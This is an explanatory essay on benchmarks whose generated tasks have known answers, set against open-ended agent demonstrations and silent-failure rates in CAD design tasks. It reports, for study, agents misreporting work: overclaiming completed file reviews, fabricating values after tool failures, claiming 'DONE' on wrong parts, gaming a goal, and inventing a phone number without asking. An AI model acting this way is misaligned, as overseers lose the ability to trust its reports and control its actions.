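# Verifiable ground truth in agent benchmarks: how generated tasks expose failures that demonstrations hide

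## Agents, tasks and known answers: the background

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring them, which researchers use to measure what an AI agent can do. In some benchmarks, people write the tasks by hand or collect them from real work such as bug reports. In others, a computer program generates the tasks, and because it builds each one from known parts, it can also record the right answer. The recorded answer is useful because an agent may work for hours, report that it has finished and be wrong, and a person reviewing the result may have no way of telling.

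### What an agent is

A language model by itself only produces text, so it cannot open a file or send an email. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop with tools. The model proposes an action, software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until something stops it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, describes an agent as a system that perceives its surroundings, keeps track of the state of its task, decides, acts and adapts to what happens. The model contributes language understanding and planning, but it does not determine what the agent can see, which actions the agent may take, where it stores its notes or how anyone checks its work.

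Those things come from the harness, the software around the model. It consists of prompts, tools, memory, and rules for continuing and stopping. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide the harness into eight components and illustrate them with an agent that does research in a web browser. Its harness keeps the list of sources between steps, retries pages that fail to load, requires the user's approval before the agent submits a form, and ends the run at a time limit. An agent's architecture is the way its model and harness are arranged, for example whether it has a memory store or a separate checking role.

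A benchmark score therefore measures a model and harness together. How much the harness matters is in dispute. Gertler and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved one of 50 programming tasks (2%) in one harness and six (12%) in another. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested whether such gaps exceed the ordinary variation between repeated runs. They ran seven models in three production harnesses, then repeated the runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard programming tasks, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness. Some pairings did differ. One harness scored 8 to 9 points below the others with one model, but 14 points above one of them with another model. A failure may therefore come from the model, the harness or the fit between them, and a single run is rarely enough to distinguish these causes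 from chance.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends several runs per task, because an agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 42% chance of passing three runs in a row. The transcript is the complete record of a run, including every tool call and intermediate result. The completion report is the message in which the agent says what it has done. The guide distinguishes both from the outcome. For example, a flight-booking agent may write "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

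### Three ways to judge a run

Suppose a company asks an agent to total a folder of forty supplier invoices. The agent opens the files, fills in a spreadsheet and reports that it processed forty invoices totaling 18,640.50.

The manager can read the report in seconds and learn that the run ended and that the agent claims success. The manager would also know if the run had crashed. But the agent reports a wrong total as confidently as a right one. *Done Is Not Correct* (Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G, 2026) describes the equivalent in mechanical design, where an agent may deliver a plausible-looking part as "done", with 97% confidence, although its bolt holes lie on a circle of the wrong diameter. A silent failure is a run that ends normally and that the agent reports as a success, but whose result is wrong.

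The manager can also inspect the output, checking that the spreadsheet has forty rows, the supplier names look familiar and the column adds up. This catches a missing file or a garbled column, but probably not a credit note for 214.20 that the agent added instead of subtracting, unless the manager goes back to the folder and redoes the job.

The remaining way is to compare the output with an answer that somebody determined beforehand. If the manager already knows that the correct total is 18,212.10, he or she can see the error immediately, without any knowledge of accounting. The comparison does not explain the error, but the discrepancy of 428.40 is exactly twice the credit note, which strongly suggests the cause.

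*Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyse company data, contains a similar case at a larger scale. Agents had to count the location reports that a courier app had sent in January. The app sends a report every half hour while a courier is online without a job, but the company's data warehouse keeps only the hourly ones. Of 47 completed runs, 29 returned exactly 13,575,751, the number of reports in the warehouse. The correct figure was 14,541,453. A reviewer without the answer key could easily have reproduced the wrong figure, and might have taken the agreement of 29 runs as confirmation. One transcript did contain a clue, as GPT-6 Astra noticed the mismatch and wrote that its count did not establish how many reports the app had sent, but submitted the count anyway.

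Transcripts are also useful when a task has a known answer. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reads them alongside pass rates, partly because a bug in the test can make a capable agent fail.

### Terms for generated tasks

The ground truth of a task is its correct answer or end state, fixed independently of the agent under test. In the invoice task, it is 18,212.10. A checker is the program that compares the agent's result with the ground truth and returns a verdict.

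A generator is a program that turns a seed and some settings into a task and its ground truth. The seed is a number that determines all the random choices, so the same seed and settings always give the same task. Each task produced this way is called an instance. To generate invoice tasks, a program could draw the amounts, add them up, store the total where the agent cannot reach it, and only then write the documents.

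Researchers have built much larger versions of this. *Priced, not passed* (Theodoro and Theodoro, 2026) generates the complete fiscal year of an imaginary Brazilian company, with invoices, journal and tax filings. The program then plants errors in the books for an agent to find, and recomputes most of the documents that depend on them so that accidental inconsistencies elsewhere don't reveal the errors. The same seed reproduces the whole company byte for byte. A smaller example, an invoice-checking task in *Skill2Env* (2026), stores both the answer and its derivation. The customer paid 12,286.82 and the corrected invoices come to 11,290.99, so the credit due is 995.83.

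A dimension is one kind of demand that a task makes, such as memory or the ordering of steps, which designers can vary or label separately. A difficulty tier is a set of generator settings, or a group of tasks, that the designers intend to be harder than the tier below. In *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), each instance combines a template, a difficulty from one to five and a seed. Raising the difficulty increases one structural quantity, such as the length of a list that the agent must work through. Rodrigues and colleagues use tiers more loosely, sorting their 13 hand-written design tasks by type, so that a part with one feature belongs to a lower tier than a part with several.

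### From toy stories to agents

The method is older than language-model agents. In 2015 Weston, Bordes and colleagues published twenty small reading tasks, known as bAbI, in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*. They argued that most questions in the reading tests of the time required several skills at once, so it was impossible to tell from a wrong answer which skill was missing. They instead generated questions from a simulated world of people, places and objects, much like a text adventure game. The program moves the characters around, describes the moves in sentences, and asks a question whose answer it looks up in the state of the world. For example, if John is in the playground and picks up the football, the program can ask where the football is and look up the answer, "playground". Each task tests one skill in the simplest available form, like a unit test in software.

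As the designers hoped, errors on the tasks could point to a specific weakness in a system. One of the systems they tried, a Memory Network, answers questions by looking up stored sentences. The original version looked up exactly two, and it scored 100% on questions that needed two facts but 20% on questions that needed three. A variant that could look up more facts scored 100% on both. Other failures were harder to explain. Weston and colleagues had not expected the network to fail on yes/no questions, and realized only in hindsight that its scoring function was too simple to handle them.

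They also argued that a system that fails a toy task will probably fail real tasks that need the same reasoning, but a system could pass all twenty and still be far from understanding text.

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) applied the approach to pictures. Its generator places three to ten simple objects in a scene, renders an image, and composes questions such as "How many red things are there?" Each question has a small program, which in this example selects the red objects and counts them. Running the program on the scene's description gives the answer. The program also lists the operations that the question requires, so Johnson and colleagues could sort errors by type of reasoning. Among other things, they found that the systems of the day struggled when they had to remember one object's attributes while comparing it with another.

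CLEVR takes its name partly from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its human observers. To prevent similar shortcuts, the generator balances the answers within each family of questions, so a system that never saw the images scored about 12.5% on questions about colour, the same as guessing among eight colours. Johnson and colleagues warned that high accuracy was not a goal in itself, since someone could hand-build a program that did well on CLEVR but was useless elsewhere.

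Generated game worlds came next, in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent through trial and reward. The ground truth in these worlds is usually an end state, such as the agent standing on the goal square, and the game itself checks whether the agent has reached it. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (2023), by Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, describes MiniGrid, a package of small grid worlds with walls, keys and doors. Designers can often change the difficulty by adjusting the size of the rooms, as *BabyAI* (2018) notes, and most MiniGrid worlds present a different room in every episode, according to *Rank the Episodes* (2021).

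Procgen, a suite of 16 games from OpenAI, provided early evidence that agents need varied training levels to generalize. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, which gave "an illusion of meaningful progress". When the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing general about the games. In a separate experiment, agents needed as many as 10,000 different training levels to do about as well on new levels as on familiar ones. The fixed sequence loosely resembles a rehearsed demonstration, but those agents had trained on the levels they were performing, whereas a language-model agent usually meets its task for the first time.

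By 2026 researchers were testing language models in such worlds. *Agentick* (Berseth et al., 2026) presents 37 generated grid tasks in six categories, including planning, memory and navigation, at four levels of difficulty. The score runs from 0 for random play to 1 for a reference solver, a program written to play each task well. The best agent scored 0.447 overall, and different agents led in different categories. Using a harness that prompted the model to reason briefly before each move multiplied its score by three to ten, a far bigger effect than Liu and Han found between production harnesses.

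*Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) goes furthest in diagnosing why agents fail. Its mazes, built on MiniGrid, contain mechanisms that the researchers can add or remove one at a time while everything else stays fixed. Five models solved 24 of 250 episodes between them, and none solved a maze that contained a switch and a gate. In the main experiment, with three of the models, agents opened doors with keys 15 times but flipped a switch only twice, even though an agent stood on a working switch in 38 of the 105 episodes that had one. The researchers conclude that the models cannot discover what an unfamiliar mechanism does. However, they deliberately showed the models images without any text description, and in a preliminary trial, removing that text had cut the number of solved episodes from 27 to 5 out of 45. Some of the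 failures may therefore come from difficulty comparing images. The researchers respond that keys and doors require the same visual ability, and the models sometimes managed those.

### The argument in four premises

The case for generated agent benchmarks draws on all of this work, and it has four premises.

1. Open-ended demonstrations, in which people judge one or a few long runs by looking at the result of a task without a fixed answer, leave some failures unseen.
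2. Comparing the result with a known answer reveals those failures, provided that the answer and the checker are themselves correct.
3. A generator supplies tasks with known answers in quantity, so that evaluators can count failures and estimate how often they occur.
4. Varying the generator's settings, ideally one at a time, locates the capability that the agent's architecture lacks.

Even if all the premises are true of generated tasks, determining how the same agent would perform at real work takes separate evidence.

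## What an open-ended demonstration shows and what it can hide

The case for generated benchmarks starts from the claim that open-ended demonstrations hide some failures. Several well-known demonstrations from early 2026 can help test this claim, because outsiders later studied what the agents made.

### Open-world evaluations, benchmarks and product demos

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, propose five criteria for recognizing what they call an open-world evaluation:

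- Openness: the agent works with live users, services or platforms, outside a closed test environment (a sandbox).
- Complexity and duration: a person would need days or weeks for the task.
- Number of tasks: there are one or a few, so that people can study each closely.
- Human intervention: people may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, such as a CAPTCHA.
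- Method of evaluation: people mainly read the agent's logs in depth, and don't rely on an average score.

No single criterion is decisive. Anthropic's C compiler project ran in a sandbox, but Kapoor and colleagues include it because it was one long task with human intervention and a qualitative assessment. The category of open-ended demonstrations is slightly wider than theirs because it also includes runs whose logs nobody studied.

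A benchmark is at the other end of most of these scales, with many precisely specified tasks that are usually graded by a program. The grading method can move a test from one category to the other. For example, OpenAI designed GDPval, a benchmark of long tasks, for grading by human experts, but people often report results from a version graded by a language model.

A product demo can look the same as an open-world evaluation, but the two differ in purpose and documentation. A company showing off a product has no obligation to report the help it gave or the attempts that failed. Kapoor and colleagues count the use of an agent on real work as an evaluation only if somebody systematically and publicly documents the agent's role. Some cases are hard to classify. In February 2026, Derrick Choi of OpenAI had an agent work on a design tool for 25 hours, during which it wrote 35,000 lines of code.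 In an essay version of their paper, Kapoor and colleagues note that, when describing the project, Choi praised the agent's planning and memory but did not seriously analyse what the finished tool could do.

The essay surveys ten such evaluations, and in some of them the failures were obvious. A Claude model playing Pokémon on a public livestream got stuck in one part of the game for nearly 80 hours. Another, running a small shop, lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, invented facts and excessive discounts. Defects in a finished product are harder to see than failures like these, which show up during the run. They are especially hard to see when the only published account comes from the people who ran the experiment, which Kapoor and colleagues found was often the case. Almost every evaluation they surveyed also lacked a clear statement of what it measured, a record of human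 interventions, public logs or a report of cost alongside capability.

### From one success to an ability

Suppose a company announces that its agent built a working payroll program over a weekend. A reader who concludes that the agent can build payroll programs is assuming that the company is not showing the best of many attempts, that it decided what "working" meant before it saw the result, that the agent did the hard parts without help, and that somebody would have noticed any serious defects. The reader is also assuming that one success is good evidence about the next attempt.

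The last of these assumptions is the easiest to quantify. An agent with a 5% success rate has a 5% chance of succeeding in a single trial, so one success in one trial rules out only success rates below 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. After *n* successes in *n* independent trials, this lower bound is 0.05 to the power 1/*n*. It is 55% after five straight successes, 74% after ten, and first exceeds 90% after 29. Anthropic's compiler cost about $20,000 to produce, so 29 runs of that project would cost about $580,000.

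Even the 5% figure assumes that the company would have published the run whatever happened. If it would have published only a success, the evidence is weaker. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time will succeed at least once in ten tries with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 0.89. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once. A reader who sees only the best of ten tries can barely tell these two agents apart, because the better one is only 1.12 times as likely to produce a success. In a single unselected run, it would be 4.5 times as likely.

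Selection needn't be dishonest, since developers naturally fix a problem and try again. But they can report the earlier attempts. Carlini did this for Anthropic's compiler in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, explaining that earlier Claude models had attempted the same project. Most could barely produce a functioning compiler, and Claude Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. This history makes it less likely that the next model, Opus 4.6, succeeded by luck, although attempts by different models are not repeat trials of the same one. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing success rates per dollar spent, or the chance of at least one success in a stated number of tries, where evaluators can afford to measure them.

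### Deciding afterwards what counts as success

On January 14, 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, announced that its agents had been building a web browser from scratch. Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents had run for close to a week and written over a million lines of code. The announcement included a video of the browser's output and a link to the code, but no build instructions and no statement of what the browser had to do for the experiment to succeed.

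The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems* called the result a working browser in its headline. Goldman (2026) wrote in *Fortune*'s *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that the agents had built and run it "with no human help".

A developer who writes under the name embedding-shapes tried to compile the code two days after the announcement and got 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), embedding-shapes reported that the project's automated checks were failing, that an open complaint on its issue tracker described the same problem, and that none of the last 100 commits (saved sets of changes) compiled cleanly. Embedding-shapes conceded that Cursor had never explicitly claimed the browser worked, but proposed that it should at least compile and display a trivial web page.

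A week later, Willison (2026) published Lin's explanation in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. Requiring every commit to compile would have slowed the agents down, so the harness tolerated small errors, which other agents usually fixed within a few commits. At their peak, the agents made thousands of commits an hour. If they kept up that pace to the end, the last 100 commits covered only a few minutes, and the failed builds are weak evidence about the rest of the week. Still, the version that Cursor invited readers to explore did not build.

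By January 19 the project had build instructions. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) reports following them and getting a browser that displayed Google's home page and Willison's own blog legibly, but with a garbled tab name and a huge plus icon near a search button. According to the later interview, an agent had switched off JavaScript, the language behind most interactive web pages, because the part that runs it was unfinished. Agents had also used existing libraries for jobs such as page layout. The goal was a browser built from scratch, but Lin had never told them which parts to write themselves.

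Whether the run succeeded depends on the standard. By embedding-shapes's minimum standard, the browser failed on January 16 and passed three days later. Lin said the real purpose was to study how large numbers of agents work together, and reported that the arrangement in the final run had solved most of the coordination problems. Kapoor and colleagues think people disagreed so sharply about the browser, and about Anthropic's compiler, because neither project clearly specified what it was measuring.

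The compiler did have a partial specification. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run, and Carlini had asked for one that could build the Linux kernel, optimize its output and work compatibly with GCC, the standard open-source compiler. Sixteen agents wrote 100,000 lines over two weeks. Their compiler built a bootable Linux for three families of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most standard suites. Carlini reported that it relied on GCC for a small piece of code needed to start Linux on ordinary PCs. The demo video also used GCC's assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, because the agents' own versions were still buggy. He also reported that the compiler produced slower code than GCC did with all optimizations turned off.

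Three days after the announcement, harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reported more problems from an independent comparison, which mindaslab's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) summarizes. Turning on optimization did not change the compiler's output. The compiled programs lacked proper debugging information, although the project page, Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*, lists debugging information as a feature. Claude wrote nearly all of that documentation, and a note in a copy of the project's README, also titled *Claude's C Compiler*, warns that the documentation may contain false claims.

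A "Hello World" program, traditionally the first a beginner writes, also failed to compile initially because the compiler could not find the system's standard files. The README's first example is a program of this kind. The fault was probably small, but a reader who knew that the compiler could build Linux would hardly have expected it.

None of this makes the compiler a failure. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM and the Swift language, reviewed the code and called it "a competent textbook implementation". Enthusiasts were comparing the compiler with what agents could do a few months earlier, while critics were comparing it with what professional compiler engineers produce.

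### Who did the work

*Fortune*'s phrase "with no human help" is roughly accurate for the browser's final week. Lin told Willison that once a run had started, nobody could steer the agents, though they could stop them. But Lin's team had first tried several ways of organizing the agents, and Lin wrote that getting them to coordinate and stay focused took extensive experimentation with prompts.

Anthropic's agents likewise wrote all the compiler's code, while Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and feedback around them. At one point all sixteen agents were stuck on the same bug while building Linux and kept overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC and only the remaining files with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve those files, and an agent could narrow it down further. The agents could locate errors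 they had been unable to separate only after a person gave them a trusted result to compare against.

In February 2026, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Claude to build vinext, a reimplementation of Next.js, a popular framework for building websites. According to Forrester's *When The Agents Take The Keyboard*, Cloudflare's chief technology officer said that no human hands had been on the keyboard. Faulkner, the engineering manager who directed the work, describes in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* spending a couple of hours planning the architecture with Claude, regularly correcting its course, and finding some of its proposed changes "just wrong". The two accounts are compatible, because Claude wrote almost every line and Faulkner made the decisions. But only Faulkner's account shows that the project is poor evidence of what an agent would do alone.

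Human help sometimes determines whether an agent succeeds. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment by Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators, who asked two coding agents to train a neural network to behave like a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed when working alone, producing solutions that gamed the goal, but one succeeded with human guidance.

Kapoor and colleagues kept a fuller record in their own evaluation, the first in a series called CRUX. They asked an agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in a harness called OpenClaw, to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They decided in advance that the main criterion would be whether the app was published. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app and submitted it within about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later.

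The team stepped in five times. They attribute four interventions to Apple's rules or to infrastructure, and one to the agent, which could not find login details they had given it earlier. One of the infrastructure problems was a crash of OpenClaw, the agent's harness, and the team acknowledges that classifying it this way was a judgment call. If the harness counts as part of the agent, the crash was also the agent's failure. The team published the list of interventions, so readers can do their own count.

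### What inspection misses

Suppose a finished program contains 20 defects and a reviewer has a 0.3 probability of noticing each one. On average, the reviewer finds six and misses 14. The chance of finding none is below 0.1%, so the reviewer will almost always list some real defects, and readers may well mistake that list for a thorough review. A second, independent reviewer of equal skill would reduce the average number missed to 9.8. In practice the gain is probably smaller, since people tend to overlook the same sorts of defects.

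Tests have the same limitation, because they cover only what somebody thought to test. Faulkner announced vinext as a "drop-in replacement" that covered 94% of Next.js's programming interface, had passed over 2,000 automated tests and was already running on a customer's site. He warned in the announcement that the software was experimental, but The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare rewrites Next.js as AI rewrites commercial open source* criticizes the placement of that warning only midway through.

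Pedhapati and Jaiswal, in *Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare's vinext*, then searched the code for security flaws with their company's AI tool. It returned 45 findings, of which they confirmed 24 by hand and rated four critical. One of the worst could give a website visitor another visitor's private data if their requests overlapped. The tests had sent only one request at a time, so they could not have caught this. Another flaw arose from a rule that Next.js follows but doesn't mention in its documentation or tests, which is to keep users' private data out of a shared store. An agent working from those sources had no way to learn the rule. Someone clicking through a vinext site would have seen working pages.

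Pedhapati and Jaiswal sell security testing, which gives them a reason to emphasize such flaws. However, the chief executive of Vercel, which makes Next.js and competes with Cloudflare, also pointed out several, and Cloudflare said it would patch them, according to Runtime's *Nice open-source project you got there*. The evidence supports the conclusion that a working site and 2,000 passing tests had not revealed these flaws, but it doesn't show that the agent's code was worse than a human team's. Pedhapati and Jaiswal say that first versions by human programmers are just as fragile, and Cloudflare's *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* (2026) describes several vulnerabilities in Next.js itself. Carlini, who used to look for security holes professionally, worries about programmers releasing software they have never verified themselves.

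In the App Store experiment, the agent invented a phone number that Apple's form required, using a range reserved for fiction, and didn't ask the team first. Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, which may have encouraged this. They recorded all its actions and checked its progress every day, but found the invented number only in a later review of the logs. Apple still approved the submission, which also had a sound switch that did nothing and a store screenshot with visible formatting errors.

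This case complicates the argument for tasks with known answers. The task had a definite end state, a published app, and the agent reached it. A checker that looked only for the app would have passed the run. To catch the phone number, the checker's designer would have had to think of testing for it. Reading the logs did catch it, but that method can miss things too. Transcripts of long runs can reach hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and Kapoor and colleagues say their own logs may contain interesting things they haven't found.

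Reviewers do better when they already know the problem well. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars of credit and computing power, and six days. The researchers who wrote the original papers had spent months on the same questions. They reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The team then spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs and found, among other problems, that the agents had proposed promising directions but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or synthetic data. The reviewers had something close to an answer key, though a biased one, since they knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

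### What a demonstration can establish

Demonstrations are most convincing as evidence that something is possible. One genuine success is enough, whether it came on the first attempt or the hundredth, and outsiders can often confirm it, as Willison did by building Cursor's browser. Annoyed by Cursor's announcement, a sceptic called embedding-shapes tried to write a browser with a single agent. After three days they had 20,000 lines of code that displayed web pages without using any third-party Rust libraries, as Willison reported in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026). This is better evidence than Cursor's video that agents can write a simple browser, because it came independently from a sceptic.

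Benchmarks are poorly suited to finding such limits of ability. Few evaluators can spend $20,000 on each of several hundred tasks, and an automated test may record a failure when an agent is merely stuck on a CAPTCHA. Kapoor and colleagues value demonstrations mainly as early warnings. They told Apple about their app four weeks before they published, because spammers might soon submit apps in bulk.

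This warning would matter even if agents rarely succeeded. The agent spent only $25 on developing and submitting the app, and most of the remaining cost of about $1,000 came from checking Apple's decision far more often than necessary. If 5% of submissions succeeded, a spammer would need 20 attempts on average for each published app, which would cost about $500 plus the cost of checking. The finding that an agent can publish an app at all is therefore useful to Apple, but it would be of little use to a business deciding whether to let an agent publish its apps unsupervised.

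Kapoor and colleagues describe the purpose of such demonstrations as eliciting the "upper bound" of what agents can do, but a success shows only that an agent can do at least this well, and it may be able to do more. AI companies justify releasing their models partly by pointing to upper limits on the risk, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. Failed demonstrations don't establish such limits either. If an agent fails both of two independent trials of the same task, its true success rate could still be as high as 78% at the 95% confidence level. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research*, the team repeated the exercise with a second model and harness and saw the same kinds of failure. This makes bad luck a less likely explanation, but an agent with a better harness might still do better.

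Despite these objections, the demonstrations show that agents could write a compiler that builds Linux, given tests that a person had carefully designed. Agents could also write a browser that displays simple pages, reproduce most of a large web framework in a week with regular direction, and get an app into Apple's store with little help. The evidence does not show that any of these products is dependable, and it gives very little indication of how often a second attempt would succeed. Single runs also cannot be used to rank agents, since the variation between runs of one agent may be larger than the difference between two agents. All these projects date from the first months of 2026. Newer models may well leave fewer defects, but another impressive run would not be enough to establish that.

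## What a silent failure is and how often it has been measured

A demonstration can show that an agent sometimes succeeds. Evaluators who want to count how often it fails without anyone noticing must first define what counts as such a failure. Rodrigues and colleagues do this in their study of mechanical design, and other researchers have counted similar failures in programming and customer service using different criteria.

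### The definition and its neighbours

The agents in the design study wrote code for mechanical parts in computer-aided design (CAD). A geometry program ran the code, built the part and measured it. An attempt was a silent failure if it met three conditions:

- The code produced a valid solid that the program could render.
- The agent explicitly claimed to be done.
- The solid failed at least one check against the specification.

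The silent-failure rate is the share of all attempts that meet all three conditions, or Pr(valid and claimed and not passed).

If the code crashes, the failure is loud because there is no part for a user to mistake for a finished one. Whether an agent reports a failure can depend on how its tool responds. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases where a tool had failed, but reported the failure honestly when the tool's response declared it.

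An agent that says it could not finish, or makes no claim, has abstained honestly. Admissions of incomplete work seem trustworthy. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the records of their work. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion contradicted the record, and the nine reports that did contradict it all claimed completion.

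A silent failure is not necessarily a lie, because a liar must believe the statement is false, and measuring a part cannot show what an agent believes. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied false reports that come closer to lying. They asked agents based on twelve models to review sets of files, then checked the record of tool calls to see whether each agent had read at least one line of every file. In 67.9% of runs, the agent had read no lines of at least one file. Of the reports on those incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, because the agent either claimed a complete review or did not mention the gap. These agents had evidence of the gap in their context, but Smyth and colleagues draw no conclusion about intent.

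Overclaiming and silent failure can also occur separately. Agents that had looked at every file still missed 32% of the defects researchers had planted, while those that falsely claimed to have looked at every file missed 58%.

In a lucky success, the result passes even though the agent did something wrong along the way. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) cites an analysis by Cao and colleagues of simulated customer-service jobs, in which 27% to 78% of the runs that the benchmark scored as successes contained procedural violations, such as skipping a required policy check. The published iPhone app with the invented phone number is a similar case. The silent-failure rate excludes all of these because it depends only on the result.

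Some cases are borderline. In the CAD study, DeepSeek-V3.2 made a flanged bushing (a sleeve with a collar) with a hole 15 mm deep instead of the required 30 mm. In its final reply, the agent noted that the hole was half as long as it should be, then ended with "DONE" and a stated confidence of 0.60. This counts as a silent failure, although anyone who read the whole reply would have seen the problem.

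### Claim precision and calibration

An agent that never claims success is useless but has a silent-failure rate of zero, so Rodrigues and colleagues also report the claim rate (the share of attempts on which the agent claims success) and claim precision (the share of those claims that are correct). If an agent claims success on 80 of 100 attempts and 76 of those claims are correct, its claim rate is 80% and its claim precision is 95%.

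The agents also stated their confidence from 0 to 1. To compute the expected calibration error, the evaluator sorts the attempts by stated confidence, divides them into groups of equal size (five in this study), and averages the gap between each group's mean confidence and its share of correct parts. Agents that had no measurements of their parts stated a mean confidence of 0.97, but only 64% of their claims were right, and their calibration error was 0.32.

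A model can have a low calibration error even when its stated confidence doesn't help a user find the bad parts. Qwen3.7-Max reported a confidence of 1.0 whether it was right or wrong. When it had measurements, it was right 95% of the time, so its calibration error was only 0.05. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, calibration has improved noticeably in recent leading models, but their ability to distinguish the tasks they will solve from those they won't has in some cases got worse.

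### Requiring a measurement before the claim

Rodrigues and colleagues wrote 13 tasks by hand, with 122 checks in total. The parts included a flange with a ring of bolt holes, a stepped shaft and an L-shaped bracket. Two tasks asked for changes to existing code. Four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max) attempted each task three times in each of three architectures, for a total of 156 attempts per architecture.

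In the single-shot architecture, the agent wrote its code once and usually claimed success in the same reply, before anything had run. In the tool-use architecture, the harness ran the code and returned the part's measurements, such as overall size, volume and the position and depth of each hole, but not the grader's tolerances or verdict. The harness accepted a claim of success only after the agent had seen measurements of its latest code. The third architecture used the same model as planner, coder and checker, and the checker received the measurements.

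| | Single-shot | Tool use | Separate checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct parts | 100 | 121 | 96 |
| Claims of success | 153 | 126 | 89 |
| Correct claims | 98 | 121 | 85 |
| Silent failures | 22 (14.1%) | 5 (3.2%) | 4 (2.6%) |
| Claim precision | 64% | 96% | 96% |

Of the 55 wrong claims in the single-shot architecture, 33 came with code that produced no valid part, so a user would have noticed the failure as soon as the code ran. The other 22 were silent failures. A user who discarded the crashes and trusted the remaining claims would have had 22 bad parts among 120, or 18%.

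The separate checker was about as precise as tool use, but on far fewer claims. It withheld approval from 11 correct parts, and 53 attempts in that architecture never produced a valid part.

The absolute rates are uncertain because there were only 13 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the single-shot rate runs from 5.8% to 24.4%, and two tasks, the bracket and a plate with recessed holes, account for 19 of the 31 silent failures in the table. The comparison between architectures is more reliable because the same models attempted the same tasks in each. Across attempts matched one to one, tool use removed 18 silent failures and added one.

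Stronger models also failed silently less often, even without measurements. Of the valid single-shot parts that agents claimed were finished, 31% of Haiku's and 37% of DeepSeek's were wrong, compared with 10% of Sonnet's and 8% of Qwen's. The data did not support the researchers' prediction that better models would mainly crash less and would improve far less on silent failures.

In tool use, unlike single-shot, the agent can get measurements and cannot claim success without them. To find out which difference mattered, the researchers ran another 156 attempts with the same measurements available but a looser rule, under which the harness accepted a claim that came with new, unmeasured code. There were 14 silent failures instead of 5, a marginal difference (p = 0.056), and Qwen had the opposite result, with none under the looser rule and two under the strict one. The looser rule had a much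 clearer effect on claim precision, which was 68% instead of 96%. The share of correct parts was 64%, the same as single-shot.

Rodrigues and colleagues credit the improvement to the claim rule, not the feedback. Making measurements available did achieve fairly little by itself, but the strict rule works by ensuring that the agent sees them before it stops. Under the looser rule, an agent could attach "DONE" to its first draft and never see any. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a strict rule would help an agent that has nothing to measure with. There is also a small chance that something else changed, because the looser-rule runs for Sonnet and Qwen took place three months after the others, and Sonnet's went through a different service.

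### A bracket with two possible depths

The third condition in the definition, failing a check, assumes that the specification settles what is correct. One of the 13 specifications was ambiguous. It called for an L-shaped bracket with a 60 × 40 mm base and a wall 8 mm thick. The bracket is 40 mm deep if the wall stands on the base and 48 mm deep if the wall stands behind it. The grader required 40 mm, which follows the usual practice for dimensioning brackets. Under the definition, an agent that delivered a 48 mm bracket and reported success had therefore failed silently.

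An audit revealed the ambiguity. One of the study's authors, a practising mechanical engineer who had written neither the specifications nor the grader, scored 81 parts without seeing the grader's results. The engineer read the bracket specification the other way and passed nine of the 13 brackets that the grader had counted as silent failures.

Whether those nine brackets were wrong depends on what the customer wanted. For a customer who needed 40 mm, they would in practice have been silent failures, even though a competent engineer might have made the same choice. The count is a less suitable measure of the agents' ability, because it treats a reasonable interpretation the same as a missing hole. Excluding the bracket task lowers the silent-failure rate to 11.1% for single-shot and 1.4% for tool use, so the ambiguous task raised both rates but did not create the difference between them.

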